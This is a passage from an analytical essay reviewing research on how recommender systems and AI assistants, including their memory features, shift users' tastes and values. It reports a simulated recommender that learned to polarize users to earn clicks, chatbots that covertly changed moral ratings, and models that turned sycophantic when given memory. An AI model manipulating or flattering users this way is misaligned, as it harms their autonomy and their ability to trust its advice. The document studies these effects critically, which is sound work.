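That rule simplifies one in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019). They call a person's interest in an item degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if a system never stops showing the item. Roughly, the conditions are that each response changes the person's interest by a limited amount, and that once the interest is strong enough in either direction, it keeps moving the same way by at least some fixed amount on average.

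Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who sees five items at a time. Of the five recommenders they tried, all but the one that picked items at random soon narrowed the feed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. The two that knew the user's interests perfectly changed them faster than the two that learned from clicks. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often a system shows any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. Their theorem doesn't apply to people who get bored, though. If Alice tired of burger videos after the fiftieth, her interest would stop growing.

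Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats all items as unrelated. Their recommender describes the user and each item with lists of numbers, and compares the lists to predict what the user will like. They assume that people always lean slightly further than the system predicts. If it gives Alice a 60% chance of liking a video, her real chance is a little higher, and if it gives her 40%, her real chance is a little lower. Whenever the system corrects its estimate, her tastes move further. The effect is largest for moderate leanings and fades as her opinions become firm.

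From this they prove that, if the items are varied enough, the system's estimate of a user's tastes never settles and grows more extreme at every step, unless it has recorded no leanings for that user. The result depends heavily on the assumption, since a system can't settle on an estimate that its users always exceed. In simulations where 1% of 100,000 items were "problematic", the system increasingly showed those items to users who were inclined to like them, and it still did so when the share was only 0.1%. It reached them through ordinary items that resembled them.

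Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week test on Facebook with 37,000 users in each of two groups. Videos with borderline nudity had made up, on average, over a quarter of what these users saw in a week. For one group, the researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So weakening the loop did not reduce engagement, but the test doesn't show that anybody's tastes changed, because people will watch less of something if a system shows them less of it.

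In both of these models, the recommender changes people only as a side effect of giving them what they seem to like. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that learned to change people in order to get more clicks, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect users' preferences.

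Kasirzadeh and Evans's system recommended thirty political articles to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. Citing research on polarization, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing the opposing side's articles makes people more likely to click on their own side's, up to a 75% chance. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying each user's side. It then showed mostly the opposing side's articles for a while before switching to mostly articles from the user's own side.

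Rough arithmetic shows why this increases clicks. Thirty left-wing articles, each with a 40% chance of a click, would get 12 clicks. If showing ten right-wing articles first raised that chance to 75%, the system would get one click from those ten and 15 from the remaining twenty left-wing articles, or 16 in all. The same incentive led a system to convert Bob, but here an algorithm found the strategy by trial and error. The system left centrists alone because the articles could not polarize them.

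The system hardly needed to tamper. A simple rule that tried sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept using the most successful one earned similar rewards, although it must also have polarized some users by accident. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system, it kept learning to tamper. They acknowledge that the simulation is much simpler than a real platform, so it shows that a recommender can learn this strategy but not how often real ones do.

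Other researchers build the drift into their models. *T-RECS* (2021) is a tool for simulating recommenders, with an option to make simulated people's tastes shift towards the items they choose. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), people's tastes also shift away from items they see and dislike. A system can then earn high rewards by changing its users' preferences while learning very little about them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lets users react to what the platform does, extending earlier models in which recommendations always influence people.

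### Penalizing the changes a system causes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to catch such effects before a company releases a new recommender. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under the new system. They then compare the predicted preferences with two sets they consider fairly safe, the preferences users started with and the ones they would have developed with a feed of random items. They train the recommender to choose items that would also score well by those safer preferences.

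They tested this on simulated users whose preferences drift towards those they expect the feed to satisfy. These users are a bit like Elster's fox, who adjusts his tastes to what he can get. The table shows how engaging the recommended items were, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-term system, no penalty | Long-term system, no penalty | Long-term system, with penalty |
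|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term system was the most engaging, but only because it had shifted users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations had no value when judged by the preferences users started with. The penalty largely fixed this, and it worked nearly as well when the system trained on predicted users instead of the simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

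The random feed is meant to approximate having no recommender, but it's an odd stand-in for ordinary life because people don't choose what to read at random. The other comparison would penalize a system for changes people welcome, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. They also chose a setting in which a long-term system would benefit from manipulating people, and they caution that the results may not carry over to real users.

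### Trials with real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

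In another of these trials, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. A third trial reduced the number of reshared posts people saw. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to an interview with Guess published by the Niskanen Center, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Garcia (2023) concludes in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that there are limits to how much changing feed algorithms can reduce polarization.

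Research on YouTube and similar sites has found that a program that blindly follows recommendations ends up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But records of real users suggest that they mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as from other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West explain this apparent contradiction with a simple simulation in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Most people don't want extreme content and pass over it when they have a choice, so the recommender may learn to show them less of it.

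*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more targeted trial that did find an effect. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Americans used X, formerly Twitter, with a browser extension installed. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days, it began moving such posts down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others.

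Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each difference is about as large as the shift in Americans' feelings towards the other party over three years. The estimates are uncertain, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but the survey after the trial did not. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, and the changes had no significant effect on how much people used it.

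The most informative trial for a personal assistant may be *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on and others switched it off.

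Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, about an eighth of the usual spread between people. For example, 25% of those who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. It did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these.

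Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for this difference. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. They would have kept seeing posts from those accounts if they had switched back to a chronological feed. People who had used the algorithm before the trial had presumably chosen many of the accounts they followed under its influence, so their feeds still reflected it after they switched it off. This may also help explain why chronological feeds had no political effect on Facebook and Instagram. The difference on X may also have arisen because people who had chosen its chronological feed before the trial differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

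### Why the simulations and the trials differ

The models can run for as long as their designers like, but these trials lasted only weeks or months. Suppose each burger video changes Alice's chance of watching the next one by a twentieth of a point instead of a whole point. After seven weeks of nothing but burgers, her chance has risen from 52% to 53.3%, which would be very hard to detect. If the same rule continued, she would be watching every burger video within a year. So a small effect after seven weeks could become a huge one later, or it could stop growing, because real people get bored, meet new friends and delete apps.

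The trials also measured political attitudes, whereas the models mostly cover what people like to watch or read. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and feelings about the other party are too rigid to change much in a short time, unlike opinions about recent events. If so, a taste for burgers or jazz might change more easily than the attitudes measured in these trials, and Alice's faith would probably change less easily. But the reranking trial changed people's feelings about the other party in a week, so the kind of post people see may matter more than whether an algorithm ranks their feed.

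Real users can also choose what they see by following some accounts, ignoring others and finding things elsewhere, while many simulated users absorb whatever the system shows them. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier research in which people's own choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to create echo chambers. However, the algorithm in the X trial influenced whom people chose to follow, which makes the two harder to separate. A chronological feed might seem to reflect only a person's free choices when the algorithm had already influenced them.

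I think the simulations are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much usually goes wrong. The trials are a reason to doubt that feeds quickly transform most people's politics. They provide very little evidence about ten years of influence on somebody's tastes, and they can't rule out large effects on a few people, since they mostly report averages.

### What carries over to an assistant

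The same basic feedback loop applies to AI assistants. If Alice's assistant suggests dinner every evening and learns from what she accepts, her orders will reflect its suggestions as well as her tastes. The better it predicts her tastes, the faster it could narrow what she eats, and most people would want an assistant that predicts their tastes well. The assistant can easily adopt Jiang and colleagues' remedy by regularly suggesting something she has never ordered.

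An assistant may influence Alice's tastes more than a feed would, because she can easily ignore a post. If the assistant orders dinner unless she objects, she will often eat what it suggests, and people often come to like what they do. It can also write its own arguments and answer her objections, though only experiments with chatbots can show how much difference that makes. But she can tell it that she's sick of burgers, while a recommender might have to infer this from the videos she skips.

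The trial on X also shows that switching a system off may not undo its influence. If the assistant encouraged Alice's ambition for three years, she may have a new job and new friends, and have lost touch with people from her church. A few weeks without the assistant would leave these changes in place. If she still approved after such a break of how she had changed, her approval would be weaker evidence that the change was legitimate than it might seem.

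Penalizing induced changes would be harder for an assistant than for a recommender. A company could give some users a random feed to see how their tastes develop, but it could hardly give them random advice about leaving medicine. It could instead give a randomly chosen group a version of the assistant that praises them less or presents the other side more often, then compare them with other users after a year. This would show the average effect on users' faith, but not the effect on Alice's.

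The company might not lose much by reducing the assistant's influence. Although the penalty substantially reduced engagement in simulation, demoting borderline videos on Facebook slightly increased engagement, and moving hostile posts down the feed on X had no measurable effect on it. But those changes targeted content that many people dislike, and users may be much more reluctant to give up an assistant's praise.

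An assistant can at least record which of a user's choices it prompted. If Alice ordered twelve burgers last month and the assistant had suggested eleven of them, the one she ordered unprompted is better evidence of her tastes than the other eleven. The assistant could also stop suggesting burgers for a few weeks and see whether she still orders them. If she does, she probably likes them now, which is what an assistant that tracks her tastes needs to know, but she might never have come to like them without its suggestions.

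## Whether conversations with assistants change what people value

Unlike a feed, an assistant can argue with Alice. Several experiments from 2026 tested how conversations with chatbots affect people. In some, the chatbot had instructions to change people's minds. In others, people changed as a side effect of ordinary conversation, which is closer to what happened with Alice's assistant. Most of the experiments measured attitudes, meaning views about particular things, such as how wrong it is to promote a relative or how comfortable it feels to confide in a chatbot. People can change many attitudes without changing the values behind them.

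### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a judge takes on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change their rating of the act, arguing for leniency if they had rated it above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

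| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. The persistence of the effect is surprising because earlier research found that people's conformity to the opinions of others fades within about three days.

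However, the first rating also determined which side the chatbot argued. Unusually high ratings tend to fall the next time people are asked, and unusually low ones tend to rise, even without any discussion. The chatbot always argued in the direction of that drift. The neutral conversations do not rule out this explanation, because their average combines high and low first ratings, whose drifts would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded it. Choosing the chatbot's side at random would have avoided the problem. A better control would also have discussed the same act without taking sides, since five minutes of thought might change a rating too.

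Even if the chatbot caused the whole shift, it may not have changed anybody's values. Someone who becomes more tolerant of the judge may still care about fairness as much as before. The conversations had only small and inconsistent effects on how much punishment participants thought people deserved, which suggests that they did not change a general principle. The researchers also chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, where opinions are probably easiest to move, so the results may not apply to a conviction as strong as Alice's faith at thirty.

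Teng and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning about the bias. If warnings have so little effect, telling Alice how her assistant influenced her may not undo much of the influence. An account of particular conversations would, however, give her more information than a general warning.

### Side effects of ordinary conversation

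Nobody told Alice's assistant to weaken her faith, so the most relevant experiment for her case is one that Shi, Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. They could choose both.

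| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the assignment was random, the contrast with the impersonal group is good evidence that personal conversations caused most of the change. People who chose their own topics also moved towards AI, but their move away from humans was not clearly larger than the impersonal group's. Participants were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings, but this is only a correlation, and people who were growing to like ChatGPT may have told it more about their feelings. The analysis included fewer than two-fifths of those who enrolled, and the study recorded whom people said they would confide in rather than whom they actually confided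 in.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people spent five minutes telling either a chatbot or a stranger about a recent emotional experience. In the chatbot group, about 68% preferred an AI to a stranger beforehand, and 70.1% said afterwards that they would choose an AI next time. In the stranger group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the final gap between the groups therefore seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected, although the questions before and after differed slightly. A good conversation with a person may change these preferences more than one with a chatbot.

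A person's preference about whom to confide in could affect their religious values. If months of evening conversations with her assistant make Alice less inclined to take her doubts to a friend from church, she will hear fewer of the friend's answers. The assistant could then contribute to her loss of faith without expressing a view about God.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a language model influences people more when it knows more about them. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model kept nothing from earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey completed beforehand. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session and found it more competent and useful. By the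 end, they were also more inclined to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Personalization did not strengthen any of these changes, and people with a personalized model approved slightly less of asking chatbots for advice than the others did.

The groups did differ in how they felt about asking friends and experts for advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants became less comfortable doing so if they used the plain model or the one with summaries, but not if they used the one with the survey profile. They suggest that a model working from a profile seems more like a machine, and so replaces a human adviser less easily. Their explanation is a guess, but Alice's assistant is more like the version with summaries.

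Everyone in this study used a chatbot, so it cannot show how people would have changed without one. Some of the shared changes may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly or from spending a week thinking about relationships. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, and suggests an assistant with no memory of Alice might influence her about as much as one that knew her well. Akbulut and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring arguments to the listener mattered less than the model's size, its training and its instructions about rhetoric.

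### What real conversations can reveal

These experiments assigned people a schedule and often a topic. Sharma and colleagues instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to rate how much each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Conversations scored high for risk of distorted value judgments if users let Claude decide moral questions for them. For instance, they asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and accepted the answer. Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion. Nearly all the users at risk of distorted value judgments had asked for Claude's moral verdicts, and few argued with the answers.

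Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 2,000, a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had acted on it. In about one in 5,500, a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they then regretted. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, but they say this is not evidence that none occurred. Their method could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, which someone content with their new values would not do. They also examined each conversation separately, so Alice's three years of encouragement would appear as hundreds of unremarkable chats about interviews and difficult days.

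### When an assistant repeats its user's views

An assistant could also keep people's values from changing by repeatedly agreeing with the values they already have. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing a user makes a model more agreeable, using two weeks of real conversations collected from 38 American students. The researchers gave five models ten stories based on posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each story ended by asking whether the narrator had been wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the narrator was at fault.

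| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with a student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

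For three of the models, a short profile of the student had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain much of the difference. Two models also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them conversations unrelated to the student, so some of the effect does not depend on information about the user. Companies have since replaced all five models with newer ones.

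Jain and colleagues also had two of the models suggest and explain government policies. Students rated a model's explanations as closer to their own views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model had correctly worked out their politics. An assistant that knows Alice well may therefore describe the world more as she already sees it.

The failure rates in Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), *PersistBench*, are much higher. In 200 test cases, a model received a list of facts about a user, including some of their beliefs or traits, and a question that called for an objective answer. The median model of 18 deferred to the user's views in 97.8% of cases, and even the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if one of three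 answers was bad. Failures fell substantially when they removed the memories, which is more informative. Passing on only the memories most similar to the question cut the average rate from 88% to 14%, but the models then missed useful memories 97% of the time instead of 20%.

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the memories for their tests, whereas Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let personal agents write their own. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user says that throwing belongings away is never right and praises a method of keeping everything. The agent records in its memory that the user prefers this method. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalog every item.

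Across 16 models, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were already inclined to accept. But the gap was still 28 points when comparing runs of the same task. Newer models relied on the claim much less often overall. With one of the two agent programs tested, the rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. Even among the latest models, the rate was more than twice as high when the agent had saved the claim.

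In 38.8% of runs, the agent also gave the claim more authority in its notes than the user had, for instance by turning a passing opinion into part of the user's philosophy. If Alice says after three miserable weeks that she is finished with medicine, her assistant might record this as a settled plan and advise her accordingly for years. Taking it back in conversation might not help much. In a test with one model, Mao and colleagues found that when users withdrew a claim, the agent's reliance on it fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. When users asked the agent to correct its notes, reliance fell to 30.3%, about the same as for claims the agent had never saved.

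None of these three studies measured whether people who hear their own views repeated keep them for longer. That seems likely, but sycophancy can also speed up a change. If Alice mentions a doubt about God, an assistant that agrees with her encourages the doubt, while one that relies on a ten-year-old note saying she is devout may slow the change.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The same kind of loop could affect a whole population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn views from people, repeat them authoritatively, and then learn from people who have become more confident in those views. Eventually the population may settle on a false belief that new evidence cannot easily dislodge. Their hypothesis concerns a group's beliefs, whereas Alice's assistant might lock in one person's values.

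In their model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, and each gathers a little new evidence at every step. The system gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating the other's opinion as equally trustworthy. People do not realize that the system's opinion already includes their own, so they count the same evidence again and again. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the right answer if

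(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to approach it otherwise. The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows each time it travels from the people to the system and back. If it is 1.2, ten round trips multiply that confidence by about six. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so early mistakes eventually outweigh everything people learn later.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Lock-in would be harder with an assistant that learned only from Alice, because N would be 2 and the two weights would have to multiply to more than 1. Either Alice would have to trust the assistant's opinion more than her own, or the assistant would have to rely on her opinion more than on its own evidence. The second is quite likely if the question is what she values, since the assistant has little other evidence. But the model assumes there is a correct answer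 that people could find by gathering evidence, and it is unclear what the correct answer would be for Alice's faith.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized the group's own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated people were told how much to trust the authority, so the results show how lock-in could happen but not how readily it would happen among real people.

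Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. It also tended to turn downwards when a new version of a model arrived, as the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from more recent users. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. People may use a new version for different tasks, and they may write about fewer subjects without valuing fewer things. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

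### A study that could detect changes over years

The longest of these experiments lasted 28 days, which is too short to establish effects over years. In the OpenAI experiment, the share of the personal group who would confide in an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in a month. That rate is very unlikely to continue, because it would bring the share to 100% within another five months.

To study changes over years, a company could enroll consenting new users in a study lasting at least five years. It would randomly assign them to versions of its assistant that differ in one respect, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations, how freely it praises people, or whether it encourages them to discuss personal matters with friends. It could pay another group to keep personal matters out of their conversations, as Shi and colleagues' impersonal group did for a month. That group would be only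 a rough baseline because its members would still use the assistant, but few people would agree to give up assistants for five years.

Participants would rate Schwartz's ten values every six months. People do not always describe themselves accurately, so the researchers would also record donations, working hours and attendance at religious services, and ask a friend or relative of each participant how that person had changed. Everyone would stop using the assistant for a month before the last survey, so that the survey would not measure only the effects of recent conversations.

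The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end of the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, slightly less than the effect of X's algorithm on political views. If only about a quarter of participants answered every survey, as in the 12-year Dutch study of values, the company would have to recruit more than 6,000 people for each group.

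Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages, so the researchers should also compare how much each person's values changed. If the values of people whose assistant remembered them changed less than those of people whose assistant did not, that would be direct evidence that an assistant's memory can limit how much people's values change.

The company would probably replace its models several times before the results came in, so it should randomize policies that it can keep the same from one model to the next, such as how freely the assistant praises people.

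## How current assistants remember, and what their makers tell them to do

An assistant can hold Alice to her diet rule only if its memory still contains the rule and shows that she meant it to bind her later. Companies have mostly designed memory to save people from repeating themselves. But the design of memory and the rules companies write for their models' behavior both affect which of a user's values an assistant can serve.

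### Four kinds of memory

Talking to a language model does not normally change the model. When Alice starts a new conversation, the model has nothing from her earlier ones unless other software supplies it. Most assistant memory is software that stores text about her and gives some of it to the model along with her new message.

The simplest kind of memory is a saved note, such as "Alice doesn't want takeaways after ten". Another kind is search over old chats. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can search a user's past conversations for relevant passages and use them in its answer. Search preserves what Alice said, but it might miss a relevant conversation, such as one about her blood pressure when she asks for a burger.

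A profile is a summary that a model writes from many conversations and keeps rewriting in the background. It is quick to read, but it replaces the user's words with the model's account of them. Finally, a user can write standing instructions. One example in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is an instruction to always give vegetarian recipes.

A standing instruction looks the most like a commitment, but it usually specifies only what the user wants by default. It leaves out what the assistant should do when she asks for something else, which is the part that matters for Holding. If a user with the vegetarian instruction asks how to roast lamb, she may be cooking for her father, giving in to a craving, or no longer a vegetarian.

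### ChatGPT, from notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI launched saved memories for ChatGPT in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's post introducing the current system, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as being told to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It forgot most of what it hadn't saved, and the saved memories went out of date. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained at the time that memories weren't linked to the conversations they came from, so deleting a chat didn't delete its memories.

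In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which reads a user's past chats and selects what to remember, so users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember things. At first dreaming only supplemented the saved notes, but in June 2026 OpenAI released a version that could replace them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of the earlier list of facts.

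OpenAI gives three goals for the new system. It should carry useful context into later chats, so that someone who has described their camera can ask for equipment that fits it. It should follow preferences and constraints, so that a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal plans. It should also stay current. For example, when a user's trip is over, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to suggesting restaurants near the user's home.

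Some users preferred the list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one says they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change very disruptive. The new system treated the settings they had written as material for a description. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything a user wants ChatGPT to keep in mind at all times, because ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. Users who can still choose between the two systems would therefore do better to put a diet rule in the older one.

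### A trip ends, but a promise may not

The Singapore example is easy because a plan to go there in July is out of date once July is over, and the user has no reason to object to the correction. OpenAI can test this sort of updating because the test questions have right answers, and by its own measure the system improved a good deal between 2025 and 2026.

Alice's promise to her church has no such date. She asked the assistant to keep up the donations even if she tried to stop, so neither the ten years that have passed nor her change of mind makes the record out of date. A memory system can correctly record that she gave the instruction at thirty and wants something else at forty without settling which should govern the payments.

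OpenAI's second and third goals can also conflict, because following a preference means applying what the user said before, while staying current means dropping it when it no longer holds. Suppose Alice mentions in three conversations that she has ordered burgers. The background process might write that she "used to avoid fast food", much as it moved the Singapore trip into the past. That update is correct if she has stopped caring about her diet, but if she has only had a bad week, it treats a lapse as a change of values and removes the rule when she needs it.

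Notes that never change have the opposite problem, because an old note that calls Alice devout could keep shaping the assistant's advice. She asked the assistant to hold her to her donations and her Sundays, not to fit every answer to her old beliefs. Dreaming should make such accidents less common.

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable memory, argues more broadly that today's personalization relies on short-term behavioral signals, which do not represent people's real goals, constraints or long-term intentions. Updating a profile more often would not by itself fix this. A system that learned from every one of Alice's midnight orders would model her habits extremely well but might become less accurate about what she values.

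### What users can see and change

The leading assistants differ in how much they infer and in how much of the past they keep.

| Assistant | What it infers | What the user can change | What is left of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A profile drawn from chats and, for some users, files and connected apps | Correct the summary, ask it not to mention something, delete memories and chats | Sources under some replies, and for some users a version history of saved memories |
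| Claude | Short files on separate topics, written during chats | Read, edit or delete each file | Links to old chats when Claude refers to them |
| Gemini | Preferences and context from past chats | View and manage a memory summary, edit or delete saved instructions | Old activity, for 18 months unless the user picks another period |
| Muse | What matters to the user, learned from conversations | Edit a memory document, or tell Muse to forget something | A record of what Muse has done |

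Users of ChatGPT can read a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary leaves some things out. The sources listed under a reply may also be incomplete. If Alice selects "Don't mention this again" next to a line about her faith, ChatGPT should bring it up less, but the chats where she discussed it remain. To remove it completely, she has to delete it everywhere it appears, which could include saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps.

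Claude's memory used to be a summary that the system rewrote every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced the present design in August 2026. Claude now saves topics during the conversation, and the user can open and correct each one. Of the four assistants, Claude seems to make it easiest for users to check what it has stored about them. But a corrected topic shows only the new version, and Anthropic describes no way to restore an earlier one. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories made from it either. Personal agents sometimes record a passing remark as a settled view, and a user who has deleted the conversation may have no other record of what she said.

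Claude also leaves out many topics by default, including health, religious beliefs and politics. Those defaults are good for privacy, but they exclude most of the values discussed here. Unless Alice changes the setting, Claude would probably not save her promise to the church, and might not save a diet rule if she said it was for her health problems. Changing the setting later affects only what she says from then on. If she turned it on at thirty-eight, Claude's memory could contain her doubts about God without the faith that came before them. Turning it off again would remove those doubts from memory.

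Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, though users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Under the default, a conversation Alice had at thirty would be deleted long before she turned forty. A standing instruction she had saved might outlast the conversation that explained why she gave it.

Switching to another company's assistant can also remove the explanation. In Google's *Make the switch*, a user asks their old assistant to summarize their preferences and relationships, then pastes the summary into Gemini. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies sell memory, Gaertner (2026) points out that no person wrote the summary in Google's demonstration. He says such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". If Alice switched at thirty-eight and didn't bring her old chats, her new assistant would start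 with her old assistant's interpretation of her. If the old assistant had influenced her values, the summary would list the results as her preferences, with no record of that influence.

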